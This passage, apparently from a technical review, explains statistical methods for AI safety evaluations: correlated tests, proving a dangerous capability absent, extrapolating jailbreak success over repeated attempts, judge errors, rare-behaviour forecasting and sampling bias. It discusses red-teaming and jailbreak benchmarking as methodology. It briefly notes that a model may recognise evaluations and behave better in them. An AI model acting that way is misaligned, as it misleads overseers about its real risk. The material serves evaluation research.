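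In one example, the target is a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000, the prior is a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 10,000, and $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ are both 5%. The theorem's formula gives these values for the confidence that the system meets the target.

| Clean tests | Confidence if tests are independent | Conservative confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 86% | 79% |
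| 20,000 | 95% | 83% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 65% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 17% |

After about 20,000 tests, further successes lower the conservative confidence. The prior gives no probability to a failure rate of exactly zero, so a long enough run without failures becomes unlikely even for a very reliable system, but it remains certain if the test always reports success.

Confidence falls towards zero because the conservative calculation assumes that only unreliable systems could have faulty tests. If faulty testing were equally likely for reliable and unreliable systems, a very long run with no observed harms would return confidence to about 63%, its value before any testing. That assumption seems to fit an assessor who only suspects that the tests are broken better. The conservative figure is a worst case for an assessor who can't rule out that the tests are broken precisely when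 the system is unsafe.

Negative correlation barely changes these results. Even if a failure never followed another failure, the chance of failing after a success would be $x/(1-x)$, which is nearly $x$ when failures are rare.

### When assuming independence is safe

A second paper, Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, replaces the continuous prior with a weaker requirement. The assessor states only a probability $\theta$ that the failure rate is no higher than an ambitious goal $\epsilon$, along with $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$. When $\phi_1$ is at least $\theta$, as in their numerical example, the lowest possible confidence in a bound $b$ after $n$ clean tests is approximately

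$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta-\phi_2)(1-b)^n + \phi_2(1-b)}.$$

The numerator represents systems that meet the goal. The second term in the denominator represents worse systems with properly varied tests, and it shrinks quickly as $n$ grows. The last term represents worse systems whose tests all pass together, and it doesn't shrink.

The example has 100,000 tests with no failures and a goal of $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$. If the tests are independent, the 99% bound on the failure rate is $4.7 \times 10^{-5}$, or about 1 in 21,000. With a $\phi_2$ of only 0.35%, Salako and Zhao report a bound of 0.1, or 1 in 10. That is about 2,100 times higher, which is closer to three orders of magnitude than the four they describe. Their printed formula gives an even higher bound of about 0.26, assuming a $\theta$ of 70%, the value that reproduces their figure for independent tests.

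A small increase in $\phi_2$ can make the bound much worse. In this example, the bound at 99% confidence is $6.2 \times 10^{-5}$ when $\phi_2$ is 0.2%, not much worse than under independence, but it rises to 0.13 when $\phi_2$ is 0.3%. This happens because a 99% claim allows only 1% of doubt after testing, and the last term alone reaches that limit when $\phi_2$ is about 0.26%. A 99% claim of this kind therefore depends on whether the assessor sets $\phi_2$ at 0.2% or 0.3%, and an assessor would find it hard to justify choosing one over the other.

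Assuming independence causes little error if the system might be completely free of faults. With $\epsilon = 0$ and the same $\theta$, a $\phi_2$ of 0.35% raises the bound only from $3.7 \times 10^{-5}$ to $4.4 \times 10^{-5}$, because a long clean run could come from a perfect system as easily as from a broken test. This exception may apply to simple protection software. Salako and Zhao don't extend it to self-driving cars, which rely on imperfect machine learning, and it would be hard to defend for a language model. Assuming independence also matters little early in testing, when the two confidence curves nearly overlap.

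A few failures followed by many more clean tests can allow more confidence than no failures at all, because the failures rule out the possibility that every test passes for the same reason. Even then, strong prior doubts about whether the tests are independent can keep the confidence at zero.

Bursts of consecutive failures do not naturally describe a language model's responses to prompts run in separate sessions, because the order of the prompts is arbitrary. The extreme case $\lambda = 1$ is more relevant, because an AI evaluation can easily have a fault that affects every trial. The evaluator can check for some of these faults by running the same procedure on a reference model known to have the dangerous capability.

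Kaur calls this a positive control and argues that evaluators cannot weigh a clean result without one. In Kaur's example, an attack procedure succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so one failed attack reduces the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the procedure instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, a failed attack reduces the odds by a factor of only 1.5. However, if the model under test recognises evaluations and behaves better in them, a reference model that doesn't do this will make the test look more sensitive than it is.

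### Tests that a capability is absent

Developers often want to claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, such as breaking into a secured network. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat this as a one-sided hypothesis test. The evaluator sets a threshold $p_0$, assumes that the model's success rate is at least $p_0$, and tries to reject this assumption with $n$ independent trials.

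For a threshold of 1% and a 5% error rate, the test requires 299 trials with no successes, 473 with at most one, or 628 with at most two. The longer versions are less likely to fail a safe model. If the true success rate is 0.1%, the model passes the 299-trial test 74% of the time, the 473-trial test 92% of the time and the 628-trial test 97% of the time. The evaluator must choose the version in advance, because extending a test after a success would raise the error rate.

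Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose using the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which can stop early. After each trial, the evaluator updates the likelihood ratio between an acceptable rate and the threshold, and stops when the ratio crosses an upper or lower limit. They report that the test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is truly absent.

Suppose the acceptable rate is 0.1%, the threshold is 1%, and the evaluator accepts a 5% chance of passing an unsafe model and a 10% chance of failing an acceptable one. Each clean trial multiplies the likelihood ratio in favor of the acceptable rate by 1.009, and each success divides it by ten. The evaluator declares the capability absent when the ratio reaches 18. A model that never succeeds reaches it after 320 trials, about a third fewer than the 473 in the fixed test. A success sets the test back by about 254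 clean trials, or ends it if it comes in the first few.

When an evaluator tests several capabilities, the chance of at least one false reassurance can grow with each test. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive two corrections. The simpler, Bonferroni, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With ten capabilities, each would need 528 clean trials instead of 299 at the 1% threshold. This correction is valid even if the capabilities are related. The other, based on the Simes procedure, is less strict but not valid under every kind of dependence. A developer who claims only that all ten capabilities are absent, and makes no claim unless every test passes, needs no correction, because if any capability is present, its own test has at most a 5% chance of missing it.

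Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply these tools to published data and conclude that several widely cited evaluations were too small for the thresholds that the accompanying policy claims imply. Their tests assume independent trials, so the shortfall is probably larger wherever the trials were correlated.

Dependence also raises the error rate of the tests. If the evaluator in the SPRT example runs the prompts family by family, 320 clean trials cover only 32 families of ten. A model with a 1% success rate would pass 320 independent trials 4% of the time, but this rises to 11% with a $\rho$ of 0.1 and 25% with a $\rho$ of 0.3. Drawing one prompt from each family would restore independence, provided the families are independent of each other.

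A hidden common cause is even more damaging when evaluators combine clean results from separate steps of a task. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a dangerous task with four milestones. The agent attempts each milestone ten times from a prepared starting point and never succeeds. They assume that no history of earlier attempts can raise the agent's chance at a milestone above the chance measured in testing. Under that assumption, if a failure sends the agent back to the start, the 40 clean trials show with 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts at individual milestones.

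These trials are compatible with a success rate of about 8.8% at every milestone. If the milestones are independent, the chance of passing all four is $0.088^4$, or 0.006%. But suppose that one hidden factor, such as whether the agent has found a particular exploit, determines the outcome of every attempt in a campaign. An agent that passes the first milestone would then pass the other three, so the chance of completing the task in four attempts would be 8.8%. The evaluator cannot distinguish between these cases by testing each milestone separately, and so also needs runs of the whole task.

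## Repeated attempts and the extrapolation to rare harms

Someone who wants a harmful answer can ask again after a refusal, and a widely used model receives far more requests than any evaluation contains. Evaluators therefore want to forecast harm over many attempts from a rate measured on a few. The usual formula assumes that every prompt carries the same risk. When risk varies between prompts, the forecast can be more than 60 times too high.

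### Unequal risk across prompts

If each attempt at a prompt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. At $p = 1\%$, this gives 63% within 100 attempts. When prompts have different probabilities $p_i$, the share of $n$ prompts that yield at least one success is on average

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^K\right].$$

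This is never higher than the formula's value at the average rate, and is usually lower. Only the first success on a prompt counts, so most extra attempts on high-risk prompts add nothing. The table compares three sets of prompts that all have an average rate of 1%. In the middle column, the rates follow a beta distribution with a $\rho$ of 0.1 between attempts at the same prompt.

| Attempts per prompt | Every prompt at 1% | Beta distribution, ρ = 0.1 | One prompt in 100 always succeeds, the rest never |
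|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.8% | 1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 20.5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 35.0% | 1% |

An evaluator who samples one response per prompt can't tell these sets apart, because each gives one harmful response per hundred on average. The formula is also misleading when used in reverse to estimate the rate per attempt. Applied to the 20.5% in the middle column, it gives 0.23%, less than a quarter of the true average.

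Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues examined this effect in data from repeated attempts at 159 HarmBench prompts (*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, 2025). On each prompt, the chance of no success fell exponentially with the number of attempts $K$, as the formula predicts. The average of this chance across prompts fell much more slowly for most models, roughly as a power of $K$.

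The difference comes from the prompts with very low rates. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the shortfall falls as $K^{-b}$ when the density of the rates near zero is proportional to $p^{b-1}$. For a beta distribution, $b$ equals the first parameter, $a$. In the middle column of the table $a$ is 0.09, so each tenfold increase in attempts removes just under a fifth of the remaining failures. Llama 3 8B was an exception because attackers succeeded on every prompt within the budget. The model had no group of very resistant prompts, so its average success rose faster.

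These results suggest forecasting from the spread of the rates instead of extending the success curve directly. On simulated data with a known exponent, this approach had about a tenth of the relative error of curve fitting. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) similarly uses a beta-binomial model to estimate success over a larger number of attempts from a small number per query.

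The extrapolation depends on the distribution of success rates near zero, which the data barely constrain. A prompt with a 0.1% success rate gives no successes in 100 attempts 90% of the time, but almost always gives at least one in 10,000. A prompt with a rate of zero also gives no successes in 100 attempts, and it never will succeed. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success follows a clean power law and models the rates with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve. Two models that fit the first 100 attempts equally well can therefore give different predictions for the next 10,000.

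The ranking of models can also change as attempts accumulate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful queries. When each model gave only its most likely response, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both answered 1.6% of the queries harmfully, and Phi-4 answered 1.0%. After 10,000 sampled responses per query, the share of queries with at least one harmful response was 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and 27.1% for Phi-4.

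### Attempt budgets, stopping rules and judges

An attack success rate usually counts a request as a success if the judge marks any permitted attempt as successful, so the rate depends on the number of attempts. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested this effect on 50 AdvBench requests, using a subset from earlier work that removes near-copies. Three of the requests still concern breaking into government databases.

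In one experiment, an attack method that allowed one response per request succeeded on 32% of requests, while another that allowed up to 25 succeeded on 64%. When both were allowed up to five, the first succeeded on 66% and the second on 16%. These gaps are about 3.4 and 5.9 ordinary standard errors, so sampling error is unlikely to explain them. However, the new limit also cut the second method from five separate searches to one, and the experiment can't separate the effect of fewer searches from that of fewer responses.

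In a second experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent each request to Llama 2 unchanged, with no attack method, and sampled 100 responses. They applied three judges: a check for refusal phrases, a trained classifier, and another language model with written scoring instructions. The share of requests counted as successes was 100% under the refusal-phrase check, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the language model. With only one response per request, it had been 0% under all three.

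The last judge's two results, 0% for single responses and 50% within 100 attempts, are compatible. If every request had the same success rate per response, 50% success within 100 attempts would imply a rate of 0.69%, and 50 single responses would then contain no successes 71% of the time. If the rate differs between requests, the average must be higher than 0.69%.

False positives could produce the same pattern. If a judge wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, the probability that it flags at least one of $K$ harmless responses is $1-(1-f)^K$. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with an assumed false positive rate of 1%, which over 50 attempts would turn 39.5% of requests into apparent successes. By the same formula, a rate of 0.69% over 100 attempts would produce the whole 50% result on a model that never gave a harmful answer. Their manual review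 found a harmful answer for about 42% of requests, so most of the 50% is probably real, but they describe the review as informal.

The errors accumulate more slowly if the judge keeps misreading responses to the same few queries, just as real successes do when some queries are riskier than others. But making many attempts per query requires an extremely accurate judge. With 10,000 responses per query, as in the tests by Angell and colleagues, independent false positives at a rate of 0.01% would flag 63% of queries. One model, Olmo-3-7B, had harmful responses on 17.9% of queries, so the judge's errors on that model can't have been both independent and that frequent. They may have been more frequent on the other models.

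A stopping rule can distort the result in the other direction. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of real success, and the attack stops as soon as a judge with a 5% false positive rate flags a success. Only 17% of requests will end with a truly harmful response, compared with 63% that would have produced at least one in 100 attempts without early stopping. Rescoring the final responses with a perfect judge would still give 17%, because most attacks stopped on a false positive before a real success could occur.

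Stopping at the first success also biases the estimated harm rate per response. If half of the prompts succeed 50% of the time and the other half never do, the average rate is 25%. But with a limit of 100 attempts, the risky prompts take two attempts on average and the safe ones take all 100. Dividing total successes by total responses then gives about 1%. An evaluator can avoid this by running a fixed number of attempts on every prompt and keeping all the responses.

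### Why a campaign is one trial

An adaptive red-team campaign counts as one trial because each probe depends on the answers to earlier ones. The chance of success changes from probe to probe, and an early mistake about where the model is weak can make every later probe fail.

Suppose a red-teamer sends 100 probes and all of them fail. If the probes are independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the success rate per probe is 3.0%. If they are instead counted as one campaign, we can conclude only that such a campaign has less than a 95% chance of succeeding, at the same confidence level. Lowering that bound below 10% would take 29 independent failed campaigns, and lowering it below 5% would take 59.

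Kaur defines independent replication as running the procedure again from the start, with a different operator or random seed and no shared state. In practice, a new operator should not see the previous operator's notes or successful prompts, and an automated attacker should begin with an empty memory. The budget and stopping rule also have to stay the same. Campaigns run with the same attack model still share that model's tendencies, so they support claims only about that attacker. An analysis that generalizes to other attackers has to treat each attacker as a cluster.

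One campaign can still be strong evidence. Kaur gives the example of a procedure that succeeds far more often against unsafe models than against acceptable ones. When the elevated harm rate is 0.1%, a single failed campaign with this procedure provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts.

### Extending the tail of the risk distribution

Repeated attempts concern a fixed set of prompts. Deployment also brings new prompts, and the riskiest of a million is likely to be worse than the riskiest of a thousand. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, to forecast how much worse. Their method has four steps:

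1. Draw $m$ queries at random and estimate each query's elicitation probability $p_i$, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi_i = -\ln(-\ln p_i)$, which runs from minus infinity to infinity as $p_i$ goes from 0 to 1.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, $\ln S = a\psi + b$, where $S$ is the share of queries with a score above $\psi$.
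4. For a deployment with $n$ queries, set $S = 1/n$, read off the score $\psi = -(\ln n + b)/a$, and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from a theorem about maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws has a distribution from one of three families. One of them, the Gumbel family, has an upper tail in which $\ln S$ falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues chose this family by analogy with how language models improve during training, then checked whether it fitted their data.

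A straight line means that $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the riskiest query's elicitation probability, shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in queries. Suppose $p$ is 0.01% for the riskiest query in 100 and 0.1% for the riskiest in 1,000. Then $-\ln p$ falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. Repeating that factor gives 0.56% for the riskiest query in 10,000, 2.1% for the riskiest in 100,000 and 5.4% for the riskiest in a million. If the estimate for the riskiest query in 1,000 had been 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the forecast for the riskiest in a million would be 14.8%.

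The fitted tail gives forecasts of the highest elicitation probability among $n$ queries, the share of queries above a chosen threshold, and the chance that at least one of $n$ responses shows the behaviour. This last probability, $1-\prod(1-p_i)$, can be high even if no single query is very risky.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Most forecasts extrapolated from 100 to 1,000 queries up to 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Because sampling enough responses would have taken a lot of compute, most tests used the probability the model assigned to a fixed target answer or to a key word in it. The table compares the method with a simpler one that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. It converts average errors on a logarithmic scale into the factor by which a typical forecast was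 off.

| Quantity forecast | Fit to the ten highest scores | Normal fit to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | about 50-fold | about 250-fold |
| Share of queries above a threshold | about 6-fold | about 4,500-fold |
| Chance of at least one target answer | about 20-fold | about 330-fold |

The tail fit was clearly better, but some of its errors were very large. It forecast the highest probability to within a factor of ten in 72% of cases. If that share and the 50-fold average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 2,500 on average. Many of these misses involved very small probabilities, since the average absolute error was below two percentage points. The tail fit's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal fit.

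In a smaller test that was closer to real use, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 responses per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each contained the relevant key word. Their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability, which covered up to 10,000 queries, were off by a factor of about 1.5. When a query with a probability above 50% appeared only in the larger set, the forecast predicted it 75% of the time. That figure is a detection rate and doesn't measure false alarms.

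They also tested whether system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose power-seeking and similar actions in multiple-choice questions. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the normal fit. The errors rose to 14 and 18 points, respectively, when no system prompt in the evaluation set had crossed 50%, which is when a developer would need a forecast.

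Choosing the ten highest estimates adds its own bias when the probabilities come from sampling. Suppose 1,000 queries all have a true probability of 1%, and the evaluator samples 100 responses to each. About 18 queries will show four or more harmful responses by chance, so the ten highest estimates will all be at least 4%, and a line through them will describe sampling noise. Sampling new responses to the selected queries and using only those removes this bias from their estimates, but the selection may still miss some of the riskiest queries.

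### Estimating a rare probability with fewer samples

All these forecasts need accurate probabilities for individual queries. If a query draws a harmful response once in 10,000 attempts, 500 samples will show none 95% of the time. Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples with importance sampling. They sample from an altered version of the model that refuses less often, then correct for the alteration. With $k$ responses $x_j$ from the altered model $q$, the estimate is

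$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{p_{\text{target}}(x_j)}{q(x_j)}\,h(x_j),$$

where $h(x_j)$ is 1 if the judge calls the response harmful and 0 if not. The ratio gives little weight to responses that the original model would rarely produce.

In an ideal case, the altered model gives harmful responses 10% of the time, and each of them is 1,000 times less likely under the original model. Then 500 samples from the altered model contain about 50 harmful responses, each with a weight of 0.001, and the estimated rate for the original model is $50 \times 0.001/500$, or 1 in 10,000. The standard error is about 13% of the estimate. Sampling the original model directly would take more than 500,000 responses to reach the same precision.

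Real weights vary from response to response, so the savings are smaller. On tests of harmful answers, flattery and invented facts, Angell and colleagues report matching direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The direct estimates used 10,000 responses per query, and the comparison on harmful answers excludes queries where none of those responses was harmful. The evidence is therefore weakest for the rarest harms. Some reported probabilities, such as 5 in a trillion, are far too small to check with 10,000 direct samples.

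The estimator is correct on average as long as the altered model can produce every harmful response that the original can. A single estimate may still be much too low if the altered model almost never produces a common type of harmful response. Most samples will then miss that type, and the estimate is right on average only because the rare sample that includes it is weighted very heavily. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators of commercial systems rarely have.

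### Paraphrases on both sides of a split

Angell and colleagues then used these estimates to predict risk on new queries. They had another language model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful queries, 7,725 in all. Paraphrasing alone could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude.

The highest of 25 risk estimates could be high partly by chance, but new samples confirmed the effect. On a subset of 100 queries, drawing 100 samples per prompt directly from Llama-3.1-8B produced at least one harmful response for 11% of the original queries and 61% of their riskiest paraphrases.

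The prediction test used a random 30% of the paraphrases as an evaluation set and the other 70% as a simulated deployment. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of evaluation queries whose probability of harm is at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries has a probability of harm above $\tau$ is $1-F(\tau)^n$. The predictions closely matched the results in the deployment set.

However, paraphrases of the same query almost certainly fell on both sides of the split. The paper describes a random split of the pooled paraphrases, with no step to keep paraphrases of the same query together. On average, each query would have 7.5 paraphrases in the evaluation set and 17.5 in the deployment set. The chance that a given query has none in the evaluation set is $0.7^{25}$, or about 1 in 7,500. The deployment set therefore contained new wordings of requests that the evaluation set covered, so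 the test provides little evidence about new requests.

The forecasts could look much worse if the split kept all paraphrases of a query together. Suppose all the paraphrases above some threshold come from three of the 309 queries. A random split of paraphrases would put examples from all three in the evaluation set. If the evaluation set contained every paraphrase of 93 randomly chosen queries, then 34% of the time it would include none of the three, and the forecast would then be zero.

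This forecast also differs from the one by Jones and colleagues in that it doesn't extrapolate the tail beyond the evaluation data. If no evaluation query exceeds $\tau$, then $F(\tau) = 1$ and the predicted risk is zero for a deployment of any size. If one of 2,318 evaluation queries exceeds $\tau$, the predicted chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries will do so is 35%, but the exact interval for the underlying share gives a plausible range of 1% to 91%. That range doesn't account for related paraphrases.

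### What the forecasts assume

Both forecasts treat future queries as independent draws, but in deployment people copy prompts from one another and retry failed requests in slightly different words. Suppose 0.1% of queries exceed a risk threshold. The chance that 1,000 independent queries include at least one of them is 63%. If the queries instead come in 40 families of 25, and the members of a family all exceed the threshold or all stay below it, the chance is 3.9%, but when such a family appears, all 25 of its queries exceed the threshold. The ten highest scores in the evaluation set may also all come from one family, in which case the fitted line describes only that family.

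The forecasts also need deployment queries to come from the same distribution as evaluation queries. Jones and colleagues ensured this by drawing both from one generator, but note that real adversaries may adapt to the model.

Extending the tail also requires that it stay regular beyond the data. Suppose one query in 50,000 exploits a weakness that ordinary queries do not, and always succeeds. An evaluation set of 1,000 queries has a 2% chance of containing such a query, while a deployment of 100,000 has an 86% chance. The ten highest scores in the evaluation would usually show no sign of the weakness. Extrapolation can also overestimate the risk. If no query can push the probability above 5%, the straight line will eventually predict probabilities above that limit.

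Refitting the line to the highest 20 or 50 scores can reveal some curvature within the data, but not a separate group of queries that the evaluation set missed. Jones and colleagues tested the method on deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the evaluation set. They expect it to extend to billions of queries, which would mean extrapolating at least a millionfold from a set of 1,000.

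## When test cases do not represent deployment

Both forecasts of rare harms assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries. If they don't, the measured harm rate is biased. The size of the bias depends on how selection relates to harm, and has an exact formula for a simple average.

### An exact formula for the error

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, considers a finite population of $N$ cases, of which a sample contains $n$, or a fraction $f = n/N$. Let $Y_j$ be 1 if case $j$ is harmful and $R_j$ be 1 if case $j$ is in the sample. The sample's harm rate is the population average of $R_jY_j$ divided by $f$, the population average of $R_j$. Subtracting the population's harm rate leaves the covariance of $R$ and $Y$ divided by $f$. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and $R$ has standard deviation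 $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, so

$$\text{error} = \rho_{\text{sel}} \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $Y$, and $\rho_{\text{sel}}$, which is unrelated to the intraclass correlation $\rho$, is the correlation across the whole population between being selected and being harmful. The identity is algebraic, so it holds however the sample was selected, as long as the recorded outcomes are correct.

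Suppose a log holds 1,000,000 conversations, 1% of them harmful, and an evaluator reviews 10,000. With a selection correlation of 0.005, the error is $0.005 \times 9.95 \times 0.0995$, or about 0.5 percentage points. The usual standard error for 10,000 independent trials is 0.1 points, so the error is five times as large. The effective sample size is approximately

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho_{\text{sel}}^2} = \frac{0.0101}{0.000025} \approx 400.$$

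A random sample of 400 conversations would do as well on average as these 10,000.

Even a correlation of 0.005 is substantial when harm is rare. If the correlation is −0.005, the sample contains about 50 harmful conversations instead of 100, which means that harmful conversations were half as likely as others to be selected. The normal 95% interval then runs from 0.37% to 0.64%, well below the true 1%. The correlation can't go much below −0.01 in this example, because at that point the sample contains no harmful conversations.

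The population's size matters too. If the log held 100 million conversations and the evaluator reviewed a million, with the same correlation, the error would still be 0.5 points, but the usual standard error would shrink to 0.01 points, making the error fifty times the standard error instead of five. Meng calls this a law of large populations and illustrates it with a survey of voters before the 2016 US presidential election. The selection correlation for reported Trump support was about −0.005. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, are about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

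Meng could calculate that correlation only because the election later revealed the true result. A sample contains no direct information about the correlation, since every case in it has $R_j = 1$. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) makes the same point about surveys of COVID-19 vaccination, and adds that an estimated correlation also includes measurement errors in the survey and in the official figures used to check it. *Big data, big problems* (2021) similarly objects that the framework leaves out every source of survey error except sampling bias. In a safety evaluation, mistakes by the judge would be an additional source of error that the formula does not cover.

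### A larger sample with the same bias

In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) simulated biased selection with PRISM, a dataset of conversations in which users rated every model response from 1 to 100. Because all 68,371 responses have ratings, the true averages are known. Users also chose between competing responses, and their ratings averaged 81.7 for the chosen responses and 54.1 for the rejected ones.

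The researchers drew samples in which rejected responses were about twice as likely to appear as chosen ones. They then estimated average satisfaction in each of 63 groups as if the samples were random, and repeated this 100 times. The bias persisted as the samples grew, and the nominal 95% intervals contained the true average much less than 95% of the time.

The reported ratings imply a bias of roughly three to four points. If ratings within a group have a standard deviation of about 29 points, coverage for a median-sized group would be about 83% when 5% of its responses are labelled and about 43% when 20% are labelled.

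The selection correlation was about 0.03 in magnitude when the sample contained 5% of responses. With the same two-to-one preference, the correlation would more than double if the sample contained 20%, because the bias stays constant while the factor $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$ shrinks. Meng suggests using correlations from past elections as a guide to future ones. An evaluator who borrows a correlation from an earlier study should check that the study sampled a similar fraction of its population.

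Adding an AI judge doesn't necessarily help. In prediction-powered inference, a judge scores every case, and human labels on a sample are used to correct the judge's average error. But if the labelled sample is biased, the correction will be too. In PRISM, users' own ratings of chosen and rejected responses differed by 28 points, but the judge's scores differed by only about 5, so they missed most of the difference that made the selection harmful.

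Safety teams can easily end up with unrepresentative samples. Kawano and colleagues note that conversations often reach a human grader because of a complaint, a flag or a reviewer's attention. Selecting conversations in these ways probably over-represents harmful ones, while relying on volunteers to share their chats might over-represent harmless ones.

### Sampling with known probabilities

A probability sample avoids this bias. The evaluator gives every case in the population a known, nonzero chance of selection, $\pi_j$, and weights each sampled outcome by $1/\pi_j$. The chances don't have to be equal. A case with a 1-in-10 chance stands for ten cases, and one with a 1-in-190 chance stands for 190. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator of the harm rate is

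$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j \in \text{sample}} \frac{Y_j}{\pi_j}.$$

It is correct on average over repeated samples, because each harmful case contributes $1/\pi_j$ with probability $\pi_j$.

Suppose an automatic filter flags 50,000 of the million conversations, and these contain 8,000 of the 10,000 harmful ones. The evaluator draws 5,000 flagged conversations and 5,000 unflagged ones.

| Group | Conversations | Sampled | Expected harmful cases in sample | Weight | Estimated harmful total |
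|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50,000 | 5,000 | 800 | 10 | 8,000 |
| Unflagged | 950,000 | 5,000 | 10.5 | 190 | 2,000 |

The unweighted rate is 8.1%, and the weighted rate is the correct 1%. The weighted estimate has a standard error of about 0.066 percentage points, compared with 0.099 for a simple random sample of 10,000, which would need more than twice as many labelled conversations to match it. About 86% of the remaining variance comes from the ten or so harmful conversations that the filter missed.

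Pinterest has used a system of this kind for over a year, which Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. It estimates the share of each day's views that went to content violating a given policy. In production, an item's chance of being drawn is proportional to its views times $(s + c)$, where $s$ is a risk score from an existing safety model and $c$ is a small constant. A language model labels the sampled items. The view counts cancel when the items are weighted, and the estimate becomes

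$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i Y_i/(s_i+c)}{\sum_i 1/(s_i+c)},$$

with both sums over the sampled items. An item with a high risk score is more likely to be drawn but counts for less. The constant keeps items with very low scores in the draw, and items without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median.

At a fixed labelling budget, using the risk score raised the share of violating items in the sample 6- to 11-fold across three policy areas. Pinterest keeps the absolute rates confidential, so outsiders can't check the estimates, but Dobi and colleagues ran simulations with a known true rate. When they made the risk score less accurate, the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true rate, while the interval widened by 27% and then 63%. A poor risk score therefore makes the estimate less precise but doesn't shift it, because the score only affects which items the system draws.

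The simulations also show that relying too heavily on the score widens the interval. Using the unaltered score narrowed the interval by about 46% compared with sampling by views alone, but raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times wider than with the unaltered score. Violating items with very low scores are then rarely sampled but carry very large weights, so a few of them dominate the estimate.

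### When weighting fails

Weighting cannot correct for cases that had no chance of selection. The weight $1/\pi_j$ is undefined when $\pi_j = 0$, and no sampled case represents the missing ones. If a log excludes voice conversations, no weighting of text conversations can show how often voice conversations end in harm. The evaluator can restrict the claim to text, assume that voice is similar, or use worst-case bounds from a contamination model. A team that writes its own test prompts has the same problem with every kind of request that nobody on the team thought of.

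Weighting also fails if the selection probabilities are wrong. When users or reviewers decide which cases reach the evaluator, the probabilities have to be estimated with a model of their behaviour. Kawano and colleagues point out that the labelled data can't confirm that model. For example, weighting by language and topic removes the bias only if selection is unrelated to harm among conversations with the same language and topic. If users within each topic report the worst conversations, the bias remains.

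As with importance sampling, very small selection probabilities make estimates unreliable even when the probabilities are correct. Suppose 1,000 harmful cases each have a 1-in-100,000 chance of selection. The sample will miss them all 99% of the time, and otherwise it will usually include one case and count it as 100,000.

Correct weights can also go out of date, because they describe the traffic the evaluator sampled from, while a safety claim about a new model concerns future traffic.

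### Benchmarks compared with real traffic

Most published harm rates come from benchmarks with no sampling probabilities. Kaur compared two of them, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Benchmark prompts had an average similarity to each other of 0.18 when measured by word frequencies and 0.19 when measured by neural embeddings. Their similarity to the user queries was about 0.06 on both measures.

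The two benchmarks were also about as far from each other (distances of 0.014 to 0.022) as from the user queries (0.014 to 0.020). Similar results on both would therefore be weak evidence that either one represents deployment.

However, the user queries are ordinary traffic, and attacks should look different from ordinary questions. Kaur acknowledges this limit and knows of no large public collection of real adversarial traffic. AdvBench could be far from typical use and still resemble what attackers send. Textual distance also doesn't measure the error in a harm rate, because that error depends on whether the over-represented prompts are also the ones that draw harmful answers.

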